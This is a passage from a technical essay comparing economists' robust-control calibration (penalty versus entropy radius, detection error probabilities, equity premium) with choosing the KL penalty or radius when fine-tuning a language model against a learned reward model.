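Economists faced the same choice between a penalty θ and a radius η. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) shows that for a given η, no θ reproduces the whole ranking of plans, but some θ leads to the same chosen plan. A plan's value under penalty θ is at most its value under radius η plus θη, because the adversary can always choose the worst model within the radius, which adds a penalty of at most θη. With the matching θ, the two are equal for the chosen plan, so any plan that ranks below it under η also ranks below it under θ. Rankings among the remaining plans can differ, as they did for the risky and safer projects. The same prices support the chosen plan under both preferences, so someone who observes only prices and consumption can't tell whether the decision-maker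 fixes θ or η.

Similarly, one cannot tell from a finished policy whether the developer fixed the penalty β or the KL radius δ. With σ = 1, β = 0.2 and δ = 12.5 both lead to the policy that gains 5 units of reward. Suppose that policy is unavailable, and she must choose between one that gains 6 at 18 nats and one that gains 3 at 4.5 nats. With the penalty, she chooses the first, because its reward minus the penalty is 2.4, compared with 2.1 for the second. With the radius, she must choose the second, because the first exceeds 12.5 nats.

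Hansen and Sargent's lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) favour fixing the radius η, because it is directly linked to how easily data could tell two models apart. To find the matching penalty θ, the slides propose guessing a value, computing the entropy it implies, and trying again until the entropy equals η. A KL controller searches for β in much the same way, but within a single training run.

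Their preference for η does not support fixing δ, however. A fixed η keeps the set of feared models the same whatever plan the decision-maker considers. In reward learning, a fixed β keeps the set of feared reward errors the same. If a developer fixes δ instead, β changes whenever the spread of the reward changes, and so do the errors she guards against.

### Does a budget stay consistent over time?

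A budget that covers several periods raises a further difficulty. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, require that if two plans are identical until today, and one of them will be better tomorrow whatever happens, that plan must be better today. They prove that a max-min decision-maker who updates each of her models by Bayes' rule meets this condition exactly when her set of models is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining the next step's probabilities from one model with what follows each outcome from any of the others always gives a model already in the set.

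An entropy budget fails this test. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations comes next, and the adversary has a budget of 0.1 nats on average. If he leaves the coin alone, he can use 0.2 nats after heads and none after tails, or the reverse, because each plan averages 0.1. Using 0.2 nats after both heads and tails averages 0.2, which is over the budget.

As a result, what the decision-maker does after heads can depend on what she would have faced after tails. Epstein and Schneider describe a saver who has the same wealth and faces the same current and future prices in two situations, but chooses differently because prices differed in a branch that never happened. An average KL radius has this property too. If the spread on the second kind of prompt falls from 3 to 1, β drops to 0.2 and the policy moves 12.5 nats on the first kind instead of 2.5, although those prompts have not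 changed.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, reply that the adversary should carry his unused budget forward and not change the probabilities he assigned to past events. Otherwise, after an unlikely event, he could pretend that it had been nearly impossible and distort everything after it while using very little of the budget. Ruling out an event that had a 1% chance uses only 0.01 nats, and distortions after an event count in proportion to its distorted probability. Hansen and Sargent concede that the rule requires a commitment and that the unused amount depends on branches that never happened, but they don't find this troubling. They add that a rectangular set also commits the decision-maker to a limit for each period.

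Epstein and Schneider would instead enlarge the set until it is rectangular. Hansen and colleagues object in their 2004 paper that this makes the set immensely larger, because the original KL constraint barely limits the probabilities the adversary can choose after an unlikely event. Multiplier preferences avoid the dispute because the adversary faces the same penalty weight θ at every date. Hansen and Sargent's later *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* also uses a penalty proportional to discounted relative entropy.

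A language model's KL divergence also accumulates token by token. If β is fixed, the best way to continue from any opening depends only on the rewards of its possible continuations. If the KL radius for the whole response is fixed instead, the best continuation also depends on the rewards reachable from other openings, because those rewards help determine β. This does little harm in ordinary training, which doesn't choose a new policy partway through a response.

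The choice between fixing the penalty and fixing the radius matters more when an algorithm allocates the KL budget during generation. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this to prevent copyright infringement. It combines a capable model that may have memorised protected books with a safe model trained on openly licensed text. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to the capable model without exceeding a set divergence from the safe one. It also limits the total divergence for every prompt, and deducts part of that budget at the start if the prompt looks memorised.

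The simplest version gives each token the same cap, like the separate limits for each period in a rectangular set. A budget of 10 nats for 100 tokens gives a cap of 0.1 nats per token. He and colleagues found this too strict, because the models agree on most tokens and the unused allowance is lost. Their preferred version carries the unused allowance forward, as Hansen and Sargent's adversary does, but the amount available depends only on the text written so far, so the objection about branches that never happened doesn't apply.

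Letting a policy save unused KL for later tokens has a drawback that would matter in reward learning. If the first 50 tokens use none, the next can use 5.1 nats, enough to raise a word's probability from 0.6% under the safe model to 100%. The constant cap would allow an increase to only about 7%. If a reward model scored a single word too highly, the policy could use all its saved KL on that word.

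## How do economists decide how much fear is reasonable?

Few people have an intuition for how large a nat is, so θ and η are hard to choose by introspection. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) instead propose that a decision-maker should fear only models that her data could not easily reject.

Economists start from rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics that the people inside a model know its true probabilities. The usual defence is that anyone with the wrong probabilities would eventually notice, but that assumes people have an infinite past to learn from. Econometricians have perhaps fifty years of quarterly figures and often can't tell rival models apart. Anderson and colleagues give the decision-maker the same short record and the same doubts. She doesn't expect to resolve those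 doubts by learning, because the data she needs would arrive too late to matter to someone who discounts the future.

### From a penalty to an error rate

To apply the rule, an economist searches for the θ whose worst-case model is as hard to detect as she wants.

1. Choose a trial θ and solve the decision problem, which gives a decision and its worst-case model.
2. Simulate many data sets from the approximating model, each as long as the historical record. For each one, work out which of the two models makes the data more probable, and count how often the worst-case model wins.
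3. Do the same with data simulated from the worst-case model, and count how often the approximating model wins.
4. Average the two error rates. The result is the detection error probability, p.
5. If p is below the chosen level, the worst-case model is too easy to detect, so raise θ. If p is above it, lower θ. Repeat until they match.

When the two models are identical, p is 0.5. It falls towards 0 as the models differ more or the record gets longer. Weighting the two error rates equally amounts to assigning each model a prior probability of one half.

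Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a way to compute p exactly, without simulation, for a class of consumption models that economists often use. The simplest case needs only a few lines.

### A small shift, repeated

Suppose each period brings a shock ε that has a standard normal distribution under the approximating model. The worst-case model lowers its mean by g and leaves its spread alone, as exponential tilting does to any normal distribution. Over N periods, the log-likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the approximating model is

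L = −g Σε − Ng²/2.

Under the approximating model, L is normal with mean −Ng²/2 and standard deviation g√N. The test wrongly picks the worst-case model when L is positive, which requires L to exceed its mean by g√N/2 standard deviations. Under the worst-case model the mean of L is +Ng²/2, and the opposite mistake has the same probability. So

p = Φ(−g√N/2),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In other words, the two means are g√N standard errors apart, and the test fails when the sample average strays more than halfway from the right one to the wrong one.

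For more complicated models, Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound that goes back to Herman Chernoff in 1952. The average error can be written as ½E[min(e^L, 1)], with the expectation taken under the approximating model. Since min(s, 1) is never more than √s,

p ≤ ½E[e^(L/2)] = ½ exp(−Ng²/8).

Their figures for N = 200 quarters (fifty years) agree with both formulas. The last column adds the total KL divergence between the two models, Ng²/2.

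| Shift g per period | p | Chernoff bound | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.336 | 0.457 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.389 | 1.00 |
| 0.14 | 0.161 | 0.306 | 1.96 |
| 0.18 | 0.102 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.079 | 0.184 | 4.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 9.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 16.00 |

The bound is loose, more than twice the true value at g = 0.18, but the two fall in the same pattern. The bound's exponent is a quarter of the total KL divergence, which is why a theory that penalises relative entropy fits well with one based on detection errors.

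In terms of the total divergence K, the exact formula is p = Φ(−√(K/2)). A p of 0.20 therefore corresponds to a total entropy budget of 1.4 nats, a p of 0.10 to 3.3 nats, and a p of 0.05 to 5.4 nats, however long the record is. A longer record spreads the same total over more periods, so four times as much data halves the shift worth fearing.

This conversion depends on the normal distribution. Other distortions with the same entropy can be much easier to detect. Suppose an adversary uses 3.3 nats to raise an event's probability from 3.7% under the approximating model to 100%. A test that checks for the event is wrong 3.7% of the time under the approximating model and never under the distorted one, so p is 0.019 instead of 0.10.

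In Anderson and colleagues' continuous-time models, an error in the volatility of the shocks would show up at once in high-frequency data, but an error in their average could go undetected for decades. The worst case therefore changes only the average, or drift, unless the model includes sudden jumps.

### Why θ has to be worked out afresh

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture with open code, compares two models of US consumption over 235 quarters. In the first, consumption follows a random walk, so every shock permanently changes its level. In the second, consumption returns to a fixed trend, closing 2% of the gap each quarter. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5% in both models.

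At p = 0.10, the worst-case model lowers the mean shock by 0.17 standard deviations for both the random walk and the trend model, but the θ that produces this shift is 5.98 for the random walk and 1.20 for the trend model. Shocks to the random walk are permanent and do more damage to lifetime utility, so the adversary gains more from each nat of KL divergence and a larger θ is needed to restrain it. An economist who used θ = 5.98 with the trend model would get a p of 0.40, and her decision-maker would fear only models that are almost impossible to tell from the original.

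If 1/θ measured risk aversion, it would be a matter of taste and should stay the same across environments. Anderson and colleagues argue that fear of misspecification should change with the environment, because it depends on what the data can reveal. The two interpretations therefore imply the same choices within one environment but require different calibrations across environments. Under the misspecification interpretation, an economist holds p fixed and recalculates θ for each environment.

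### How much of the equity premium can fear explain?

Economists developed the method largely to explain share prices. Shares have earned much more than safe assets. Economists usually measure this premium with the Sharpe ratio, the extra expected return per unit of standard deviation, which Anderson and colleagues put at about 0.25 in quarterly data. Total consumption varies so little from quarter to quarter that plausible levels of risk aversion explain only a small part of the premium, a problem known as the equity premium puzzle.

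An investor who plans for shocks whose mean is g standard deviations lower will hold an asset that moves with those shocks only if it offers g more expected return per unit of standard deviation. Fear therefore adds g to the Sharpe ratio, and the first column of the table above shows how much of the ratio fear can account for. At p = 0.10, it can account for 0.18, or 72% of the total.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that plausible fear explains a substantial fraction of the premium, but not all of it. They repeated the exercise with a household that saves to smooth its consumption. Saving protects the household well against temporary swings in income, so the adversary concentrates on lasting ones. In 1,000 simulations for each θ, the error rates were close to those in the table for small shifts but lower for large ones (0.054 instead of 0.079 at g = 0.20). Anderson and colleagues judge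 that detection in this model stays difficult up to about half the observed ratio.

*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009), the paper on which the lecture is based, reaches a more favourable result. In it, plausible values of p bring the model's asset prices close to what the return data require. By QuantEcon's formulas, both consumption models match the observed Sharpe ratio when p is about 0.03. Matching it with risk aversion instead takes a coefficient of about 50 in the random-walk model and about 245 in the trend model. Robert Lucas had objected that nobody finds coefficients of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages for risky jobs.

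The agreement between the two models at the same p is not independent evidence that investors are afraid. With a constant normal shift, p and N alone determine g, and g accounts for nearly all of the Sharpe ratio, so any two such models must agree.

The two readings do imply different benefits from stabilising the economy. In the lecture's random-walk model at p = 0.10, removing ordinary fluctuations is worth 0.25% of consumption, and removing both fluctuations and doubt is worth 8.9%. If investors are fearful, share prices mostly reflect what investors would pay to know the right model, and reveal little about the benefit of smoother consumption.

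Kurt Lewis and Charles Whiteman found that fear of misspecification could account for the volatility of share prices, then used a version of detection errors to check whether that fear was excessive (described in Djeutem and Kasa, 2012).

### Estimates that allow for a wrong model

Econometricians face a similar choice when they use a model they don't fully believe. In *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) surround a reference model with a neighbourhood of alternatives and look for the estimate with the smallest worst-case mean squared error within it. They follow Hansen and Sargent in using a detection error probability to set the size of the neighbourhood.

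One of Bonhomme and Weidner's examples is a regression where the explanatory variable may be related to causes the researcher left out. Ordinary least squares does not correct for this. The method of instrumental variables does, but it can be imprecise or even fail. Their estimate lies between the two, and moves towards instrumental variables as the neighbourhood grows. They shrink the neighbourhood in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. Holding p fixed gives the same rate in the normal example, because Ng² must then stay constant.

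They also apply the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Economists had fitted a model of schooling to villages outside the programme and used it to predict the programme's effects. Bonhomme and Weidner ask what happens to these predictions if taking part carries a stigma that changes how families value schooling. Their method gives an estimate for each p, so a reader can see how much doubt would change a conclusion. A researcher can report all of these estimates without defending any single p, but a policymaker who has to act must still choose one.

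### Letting the evidence set the fear

In the five-step procedure, the historical record determines the length of the simulated data and perhaps the parameters of the approximating model. No step checks how well that model fits the record. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the amount of fear depend on that fit.

His decision-maker has a set of models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. She also keeps track of how much better the best unrestricted model explains her data than the best of her own models does. Write LLR for that advantage, the difference in log-likelihood after t periods. Her robustness parameter is then

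θ = c / (LLR/t),

where c is a positive constant. If one of her models is right, LLR/t tends to zero, θ grows without limit, and she ends up trusting her models. If they are all wrong, LLR/t settles at the KL divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model, so some fear remains.

Lanzani illustrates the danger of having no fear with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The decision-maker considers only two models, one with heads at 90% and the other at 40%. She wins 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if she doesn't bet. The 40% model fits better, with a divergence of 0.081 nats against 0.311, so a Bayesian who trusts her models comes to believe it. She keeps betting on tails forever and loses an average of 0.2 per bet.

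With Lanzani's rule, θ settles at c/0.081, and a bet on tails is worth

−θ log(0.6e^(−1/θ) + 0.4e^(1/θ)).

This is negative when θ is below 2.47, that is, when c is below 0.2. With c = 0.1, for example, the bet is worth −0.19, so she declines it.

Calibrating by detection errors would not protect her if she recalibrated with the same p as her record grew. The permitted shift shrinks as N rises, so she would eventually trust the 40% model almost completely and keep losing. In practice she would probably notice that the coin kept landing heads, but only through some check outside the procedure.

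Lanzani wants a decision rule to be both safe and consistent. A rule is safe if its long-run average payoff is at least about what the decision-maker could guarantee whatever happened, which is 0 for the coin. It is consistent if, whenever one of her models is very nearly right, she eventually does about as well as someone who knows the truth. Maximizing ordinary expected utility isn't safe, and always planning for the worst isn't consistent. Lanzani finds that Hansen and Sargent's original version, where θ doesn't respond to evidence, can't be both.

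He proves that for each decision problem of a certain kind, some c makes his rule both safe and consistent to within any chosen tolerance. The main condition is that the same model fits best whatever action the decision-maker takes. In some of these problems, any rule whose response to LLR/t is stronger or weaker than proportional fails at least one of these two tests. A decision-maker with wrong models may settle on an action in the long run. If her rule is too lenient, that action will be one she would choose with no fear, and if her rule is too demanding, it will be one that is best in the worst case.

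Her behaviour may never settle, however. If a central bank follows a cautious policy, its models may fit the results well, so it loses its fear and tries something bolder. The models then fit the results badly, and the bank becomes fearful again and returns to the cautious policy.

The proof doesn't give a value of c that works for every problem. Lanzani accepts this, arguing that the harm from a wrong model depends on what someone uses it for. So his rule sets how fear should change with new evidence, but the decision-maker still has to choose a number, c instead of p.

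### What does a p of 0.10 allow?

The usual choices of p are conventions. The lecture calls 0.10 conservative and also discusses values from 0.05 to 0.20. Anderson and colleagues set no single cut-off, but they regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect and a shift of 0.40 as easy. In their main table, the hard-to-detect shifts correspond to a p above about 0.08.

The choice within that range greatly affects the answer. The table uses the constant shift with N = 200. Its last two columns are for the case where the average shock in the actual record equals the approximating model's mean, as it will if someone fitted the model to that record.

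| p | Shift g | Share of a Sharpe ratio of 0.25 | Distance between the means, in standard errors | Probability of the worst-case model, given the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 48% | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 72% | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 93% | 3.3 | 0.004 |

Fear explains about half of the equity premium at one end of the range and nearly all of it at the other. A longer record permits a smaller shift. At p = 0.10, using 130 years of data instead of 50 would reduce the permitted shift from 0.18 to 0.11.

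The last two columns also show that a p of 0.10 is more permissive than it sounds. A significance test at the 5% level rejects any mean more than 1.96 standard errors from the sample average, so it would reject the worst-case models at p = 0.10 and p = 0.05. A decision-maker who starts with even odds would give the worst-case model at p = 0.10 a probability of 4% after seeing the record. This is lower than 0.10 because p averages over all the records that might have occurred, and she has already seen hers. To keep the worst-case mean within two standard errors of the estimate, she needs a p of at least 0.16. At p = 0.03, which matches the whole Sharpe ratio, the worst-case mean is 3.8 standard errors away.

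This weakens the claim that moderate fear explains the whole premium. It is less of a problem for the method, because economists can always choose a stricter p, and raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 only halves the shift. In the lecture's example, θ differed by a factor of five between two models at the same p.

Anderson and colleagues concede that their test is too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, gives them equal odds, treats both mistakes as equally bad, and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. An analyst who didn't know which alternative to look for would have more trouble detecting it, so in that respect the test overstates what the data can rule out. Similar bounds exist for comparisons of several models and for analysts who can wait for more data.

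The approximating model may also be only one of several serious candidates. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) describes an investor who distrusts a whole set of structured models. She particularly fears that slow growth will last and that fast growth won't, so her pessimism changes with the state of the economy instead of staying at a constant g.

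### Hard to detect is not the same as likely

A detection error probability measures how well a given data record can distinguish two models. It doesn't account for theory, evidence from other countries or anything else that might make one of the models far-fetched, so Sims's advice to inspect the worst-case beliefs is a useful supplement. In the random-walk model at p = 0.10, the worst case lowers annual consumption growth from about 2.0% to 1.6%. Few economists would call that growth rate absurd, but it leaves consumption 18% lower after sixty years.

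A more serious difficulty arises when the data contain no information about the error. If stigma affects only families in the Mexican programme, data from villages outside it look the same whether the stigma is slight or severe. p is then 0.5 for any amount of stigma, so the test sets no limit on how much stigma to fear. Economists have to set that limit from other knowledge or collect data from villages inside the programme. The same difficulty could arise with a reward model trained on comparisons that leave out some kinds of response.

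The limit also depends on how the decision-maker describes her doubts. Onatski and Williams (2003) point out in *Modeling Model Uncertainty* that this is why studies of "robust" monetary policy recommend caution in some cases and aggression in others. Barlevy's survey includes examples of both.

They demonstrate the problem with a small model of US inflation and output. They first describe the doubt as errors of any form whose total size is limited, and let the limit grow very large. The robust rule then raises interest rates by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and 1.41 for each point of output above its normal level. When they instead describe the doubt as uncertainty about the model's estimated coefficients, the same robust rule makes the economy unstable for some coefficients inside a 20% confidence region, a small region around the estimates. A version of the Taylor rule, with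 responses of 1.5 to inflation and 0.5 to output, keeps the economy stable throughout a 60% region.

The robust rule fails because nobody knows exactly how strongly output responds to interest rates. The errors from this uncertainty grow as the central bank moves rates further, but the general description of uncertainty doesn't connect the size of the errors to the bank's policy.

Choosing a better p would not have revealed the problem. The squared distance between the estimates and the coefficients that make the economy unstable is 6.15, measured in standard errors and allowing for correlations. If the estimates are roughly normal, the constant-shift formula gives a p of Φ(−√6.15/2), or 0.11, so a policymaker with a cut-off of 0.10 should have guarded against those coefficients.

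Onatski and Williams prefer to estimate the model's likely errors from data, but this also involves choices. They include 50% of the plausible errors at each frequency, a figure they call arbitrary. Many of their robust rules are aggressive mainly because of possible errors in the very long run, which their model was not built to describe. When they consider only errors that play out over 6 to 32 quarters, the length of a business cycle, the robust rules become less aggressive.

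## Can detection errors set the pessimism for a reward model?

Onatski and Williams found that a policymaker who describes her doubts badly can end up with a bad rule, however she calibrates it. A developer therefore has to decide what she doubts about r̂ before she chooses a p. In reward learning, r̂ replaces the approximating model, the human comparisons replace the historical record, and p can again be somewhere between 0.05 and 0.20. The worst-case model is harder to identify. It could be the reward that the adversary behind the KL penalty leaves, or a shift in some part of the estimate.

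Nobody seems to have published a calibration of this kind. Hahami and colleagues come closest, but they tie θ to β rather than to an error rate. The calculations below are therefore original and depend on simple assumptions.

### Why the test can't choose β

At the optimum, the adversary behind the KL penalty leaves every response with the same reward. Changing β changes only the level of that reward, which comparisons can't determine, so the worst case predicts a 50–50 split on every pair for every β. A developer who finds p too low therefore can't raise it by changing β, as an economist can by raising θ.

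That p is also very low. Suppose r̂ puts a gap of 1 between the two responses in every comparison, so that judges should pick the higher-scoring one 73.1% of the time. For n comparisons, Chernoff's bound is

p ≤ ½[√(0.731 × 0.5) + √(0.269 × 0.5)]ⁿ.

The bracket equals 0.971, so 100 comparisons reduce the bound to 0.027 (the error probability itself is about 0.008). Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons, which would put the bound below one in a billion even if the gaps were only 0.1. By the economists' standard, someone with that much data should not fear a flat reward.

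The test does work on a policy that is already trained. The performance floor from the duality holds for any coefficient, so the developer can calculate it with a coefficient b that differs from the β she trained with. The most damaging error is then b log(π/π_ref). If the policy is optimal for β, this error shrinks every reward gap by a fraction b/β. With 400 comparisons, gaps of 1 and a p of 0.2, the adversary can shrink the gaps by 19%, so for a policy trained at β = 0.1 she would deduct 0.019 per nat of KL divergence. Because the adversary shrinks every gap in the same proportion, this deduction allows for an overconfident reward model but not for one that scores long summaries too highly.

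### Shifting one gap

The adversary could instead shift a single gap. Suppose r̂ scores two kinds of response about equally, and the developer fears that the first is really worse by d. If r̂ is right, judges pick the first kind half the time. If her fear is right, they pick it about ½ − d/4 of the time, because the logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero. Over n comparisons, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which puts the two predictions d√n/2 standard errors apart. The economists' formula for a constant shift, with g = d/2, then gives

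p ≈ Φ(−d√n/4).

With 400 comparisons, a detection error probability of 0.2 allows a shift of 0.17, and a probability of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.26. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves both shifts.

When one response clearly wins, a change in the gap has little effect on judges' choices, so each comparison is less informative and the permitted shift is larger.

| Gap according to r̂ | Standard error, 400 comparisons | Largest shift at p = 0.2 | Largest shift at p = 0.1 |
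|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In every row the shift is 1.68 standard errors at p = 0.2 and 2.56 at p = 0.1. If the estimate is roughly normal and the developer starts with a flat prior, meaning she considers all gaps equally likely before seeing data, the standard error is also her posterior standard deviation. Holding p fixed therefore subtracts a set number of standard deviations, c, from each estimated gap. She would give a probability of 4.6% to the true gap being below the reduced estimate when c is 1.68, and 0.5% when c is 2.56.

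An adversary with the matching entropy budget, 1.4 nats for p = 0.2 or 3.3 nats for p = 0.1, makes the same deduction. The method is therefore better suited to setting η than θ. With a fixed θ, the worst-case mean falls by the variance divided by θ, so a developer who wanted the same p for every response would need a different θ for each one.

Under Hahami and colleagues' rule, with θ = β, the worst-case mean is s/β standard deviations below the estimate, where s is the standard deviation of the response's reward. If s is 0.25, a β of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.5 standard deviations, which implies a p of 0.11. Economists would consider that value ordinary. A β of 0.03 gives a gap of 8.3 standard deviations and a p of about 0.00002.

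All this requires a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the reward remains after the comparisons. An ensemble like the one Banerjee and colleagues trained may not provide one, because its members differ only through randomness in training. Hahami and colleagues suggest putting a Bayesian model on the reward model's last layer, which gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. They also warn that the usual Bradley–Terry training harms calibration, because it gives narrow and overwhelming preferences the same label.

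### One shift, or every shift?

Subtracting standard deviations is familiar in statistics as a lower confidence bound. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use one to protect a policy from errors in a learned reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the response, and they estimate the weights from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − α, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most about

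C√((k + log(1/α))/n),

where C is a constant and the measure of distance gives more weight to directions that the comparisons cover well. They value each policy at the lowest reward that any weights within this distance would give it. The deduction has the same form as the one in Zhang and colleagues' method, and the theorem says how its size should change with the data.

Zhu and colleagues also show that this caution can be necessary. They construct a problem with four responses where a developer who picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons she has. If she uses the lower bound instead, her loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They prove that, up to a constant, no other method has a better guarantee across problems with similar coverage.

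Their deduction grows with the number of features, while a fixed p gives the same c for one feature or a thousand. A region that contains a single weight with 95% probability extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, but one that contains a thousand weights at once with the same probability extends 33 standard deviations in every direction.

The wider region protects against the overestimation that selection causes. A detection test compares r̂ with one alternative, but training searches through many responses for those that r̂ scores highest, and these tend to be ones it overrates. Suppose several responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors. The highest-scoring of 13 is then overrated by about 1.68 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 120 by about 2.56. A language model has far more than 120 responses to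 choose from. Someone with a flat prior would miss this problem, because they consider every true reward equally likely and so have no reason to suspect the highest estimate. Anderson and colleagues conceded that comparing two models is too simple, and this limitation matters more for reward models than it did for share prices.

Thirty-three standard deviations is probably too many, since training doesn't push in every direction at once. The theorem also doesn't give a figure to use in practice, because it leaves C unspecified and assumes the features are known, whereas a real reward model learns its features from the same comparisons. So Zhu and colleagues' bound indicates how caution should vary with n and k, and the detection test gives a number for one shift that the developer has already named.

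### Sets that shrink as data grow

If p is fixed at 0.2, an adversary can use 0.0035 nats on each of 400 comparisons, and a thousandth of that on each of 400,000. Bonhomme and Weidner shrink their neighbourhoods at this rate, and one reason they give is that bias and sampling noise then both still matter as the sample grows.

Some robust training methods use sets far larger than this. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains reward models on about 400,000 comparisons while an adversary shifts the distribution of the data. It measures the shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, a small model scored as follows.

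| Largest total variation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 |

The improvement at 0.2 is about as large as the standard errors, so it may be chance, but the decline after that is clear. With 400,000 independent comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a p of at least 0.2 rules out any total variation above 0.003. A limit of 0.2 on total variation is about 70 times that. If the small improvement is real, the adversary must have protected against something other than sampling noise.

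### From an error rate to a KL radius

To turn c into a KL radius, the developer needs to know how the error in r̂ grows as the policy moves. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy at K nats gains σ√(2K) in learned reward. Suppose the error in that gain has a standard deviation of sK, where s now stands for the error per nat. A developer who subtracts c standard deviations then maximises

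σ√(2K) − csK.

The slope is σ/√(2K) − cs, which is zero at

K = σ²/(2c²s²).

For σ = 1 and s = 0.15, the results are as follows.

| p | c | KL radius (nats) | Matching β | Gain in learned reward | Gain after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.68 | 7.8 | 0.25 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
| 0.10 | 2.56 | 3.4 | 0.38 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 3.29 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 1.01 |

The deduction always cancels half the gain at the best radius and all of it at four times that radius. With a c of 33, the best radius would be 0.02 nats, and the policy would hardly change. Choosing between one shift and every shift therefore matters much more than choosing between a p of 0.2 and a p of 0.05.

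A deduction of csK is itself a KL penalty, with β equal to cs. That β is right for a developer who believes that the error's standard deviation grows in proportion to the divergence, by s per nat. At a p of 0.2, Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1 suits a reward model whose error grows by 0.06 standard deviations of reward per nat, and 0.03 suits one whose error grows by 0.018. At 10 nats those errors would be 0.6 and 0.18. A value of β is much easier to judge in this form, and in principle a developer could measure s by having people rate policies at several distances.

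*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lets the feared error grow linearly with KL. Its allowance for each prompt is a base amount plus a coefficient times the divergence. The paper sets the base amount with pilot runs and treats the coefficient as a tuning parameter, so neither comes from a detection test. It justifies the linear form with the same inequality that gives the performance floor, but that inequality only gives an upper bound on the error and doesn't establish that the error grows linearly.

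If the standard deviation instead grows as t√K, for some constant t, the developer maximises (σ√2 − ct)√K. She should make K as large as she can if ct is less than σ√2, and keep it at zero otherwise.

Both patterns appear in a simple model. Suppose reward depends only on an answer's length, which has a normal distribution under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1, and r̂ rises by 1 for each unit of length. The optimal policy at K nats raises average length by √(2K). If the developer is unsure only about the slope, the error in the gain grows as √K. About 14 comparisons of random pairs of reference answers are enough to rule out a slope of zero at p = 0.2, and about 33 at p = 0.1. After that, a developer following the method would lengthen answers without limit.

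Now suppose the reward may also bend, with an extra term −a × length². The average squared length rises by 2K, so an unknown a produces an error in proportion to K. About 440 comparisons, with an estimated a of zero, leave a standard error of 0.075, which makes s equal to 0.15 and gives the radii in the table. (Doubt about the slope adds little at these distances.)

The radius in this model grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 64,832 comparisons, it would be more than 1,100 nats at p = 0.2, and the average answer would be 48 standard deviations longer than before. No judge would have seen an answer anywhere near that long. The error looks small at that length only because the model assumes that one smooth curve describes answers of every length.

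### Errors on responses that nobody compared

Without such an assumption, p places no limit on errors in responses that the comparisons leave out. Suppose judges compare 64,832 random pairs from the reference policy, and the developer fears that r̂ overrates one kind of response. Only pairs with exactly one response of that kind can help detect this error. The table gives the expected number of these pairs and the shift they allow, assuming the estimated gaps are near zero and r̂ is right about everything else. The last column repeats the most that the adversary behind the KL penalty can overrate the same kind of response, taking one standard deviation of reward to be one unit of log-odds.

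| Share of the reference policy's responses | Informative pairs | Largest shift at p = 0.2 | KL-penalty limit at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11,670 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,284 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 130 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | no limit | 1.38 |

For a kind of response with share q, the shift the data allow grows roughly as 1/√q, while the KL-penalty limit grows only as log(1/q). So at β = 0.1, the KL penalty is more pessimistic than sampling noise requires for common responses, and less pessimistic for those rarer than about one in 10,000. No choice of β would make the two limits agree for every q.

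In the last row, there is an 88% chance that no comparison includes the response. In that case, the comparisons look the same whether r̂ is right about the response or wrong by 1 or by 100, and p is 0.5 in each case. The developer is in the same position as the economists who had data only from villages without the Mexican school programme. Collecting more pairs from the reference policy helps very slowly, because the developer would need about half a million pairs to get, on average, one informative pair that includes such a response.

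A small KL radius doesn't stop the policy from giving these responses either. A policy can raise a response from one answer in a million to one in ten at a divergence of only 1.1 nats. Within the 3.4-nat radius for p = 0.1, it can give that response 29% of the time. It will do so only if r̂ scores the response very highly, but nobody has tested r̂ for that error.

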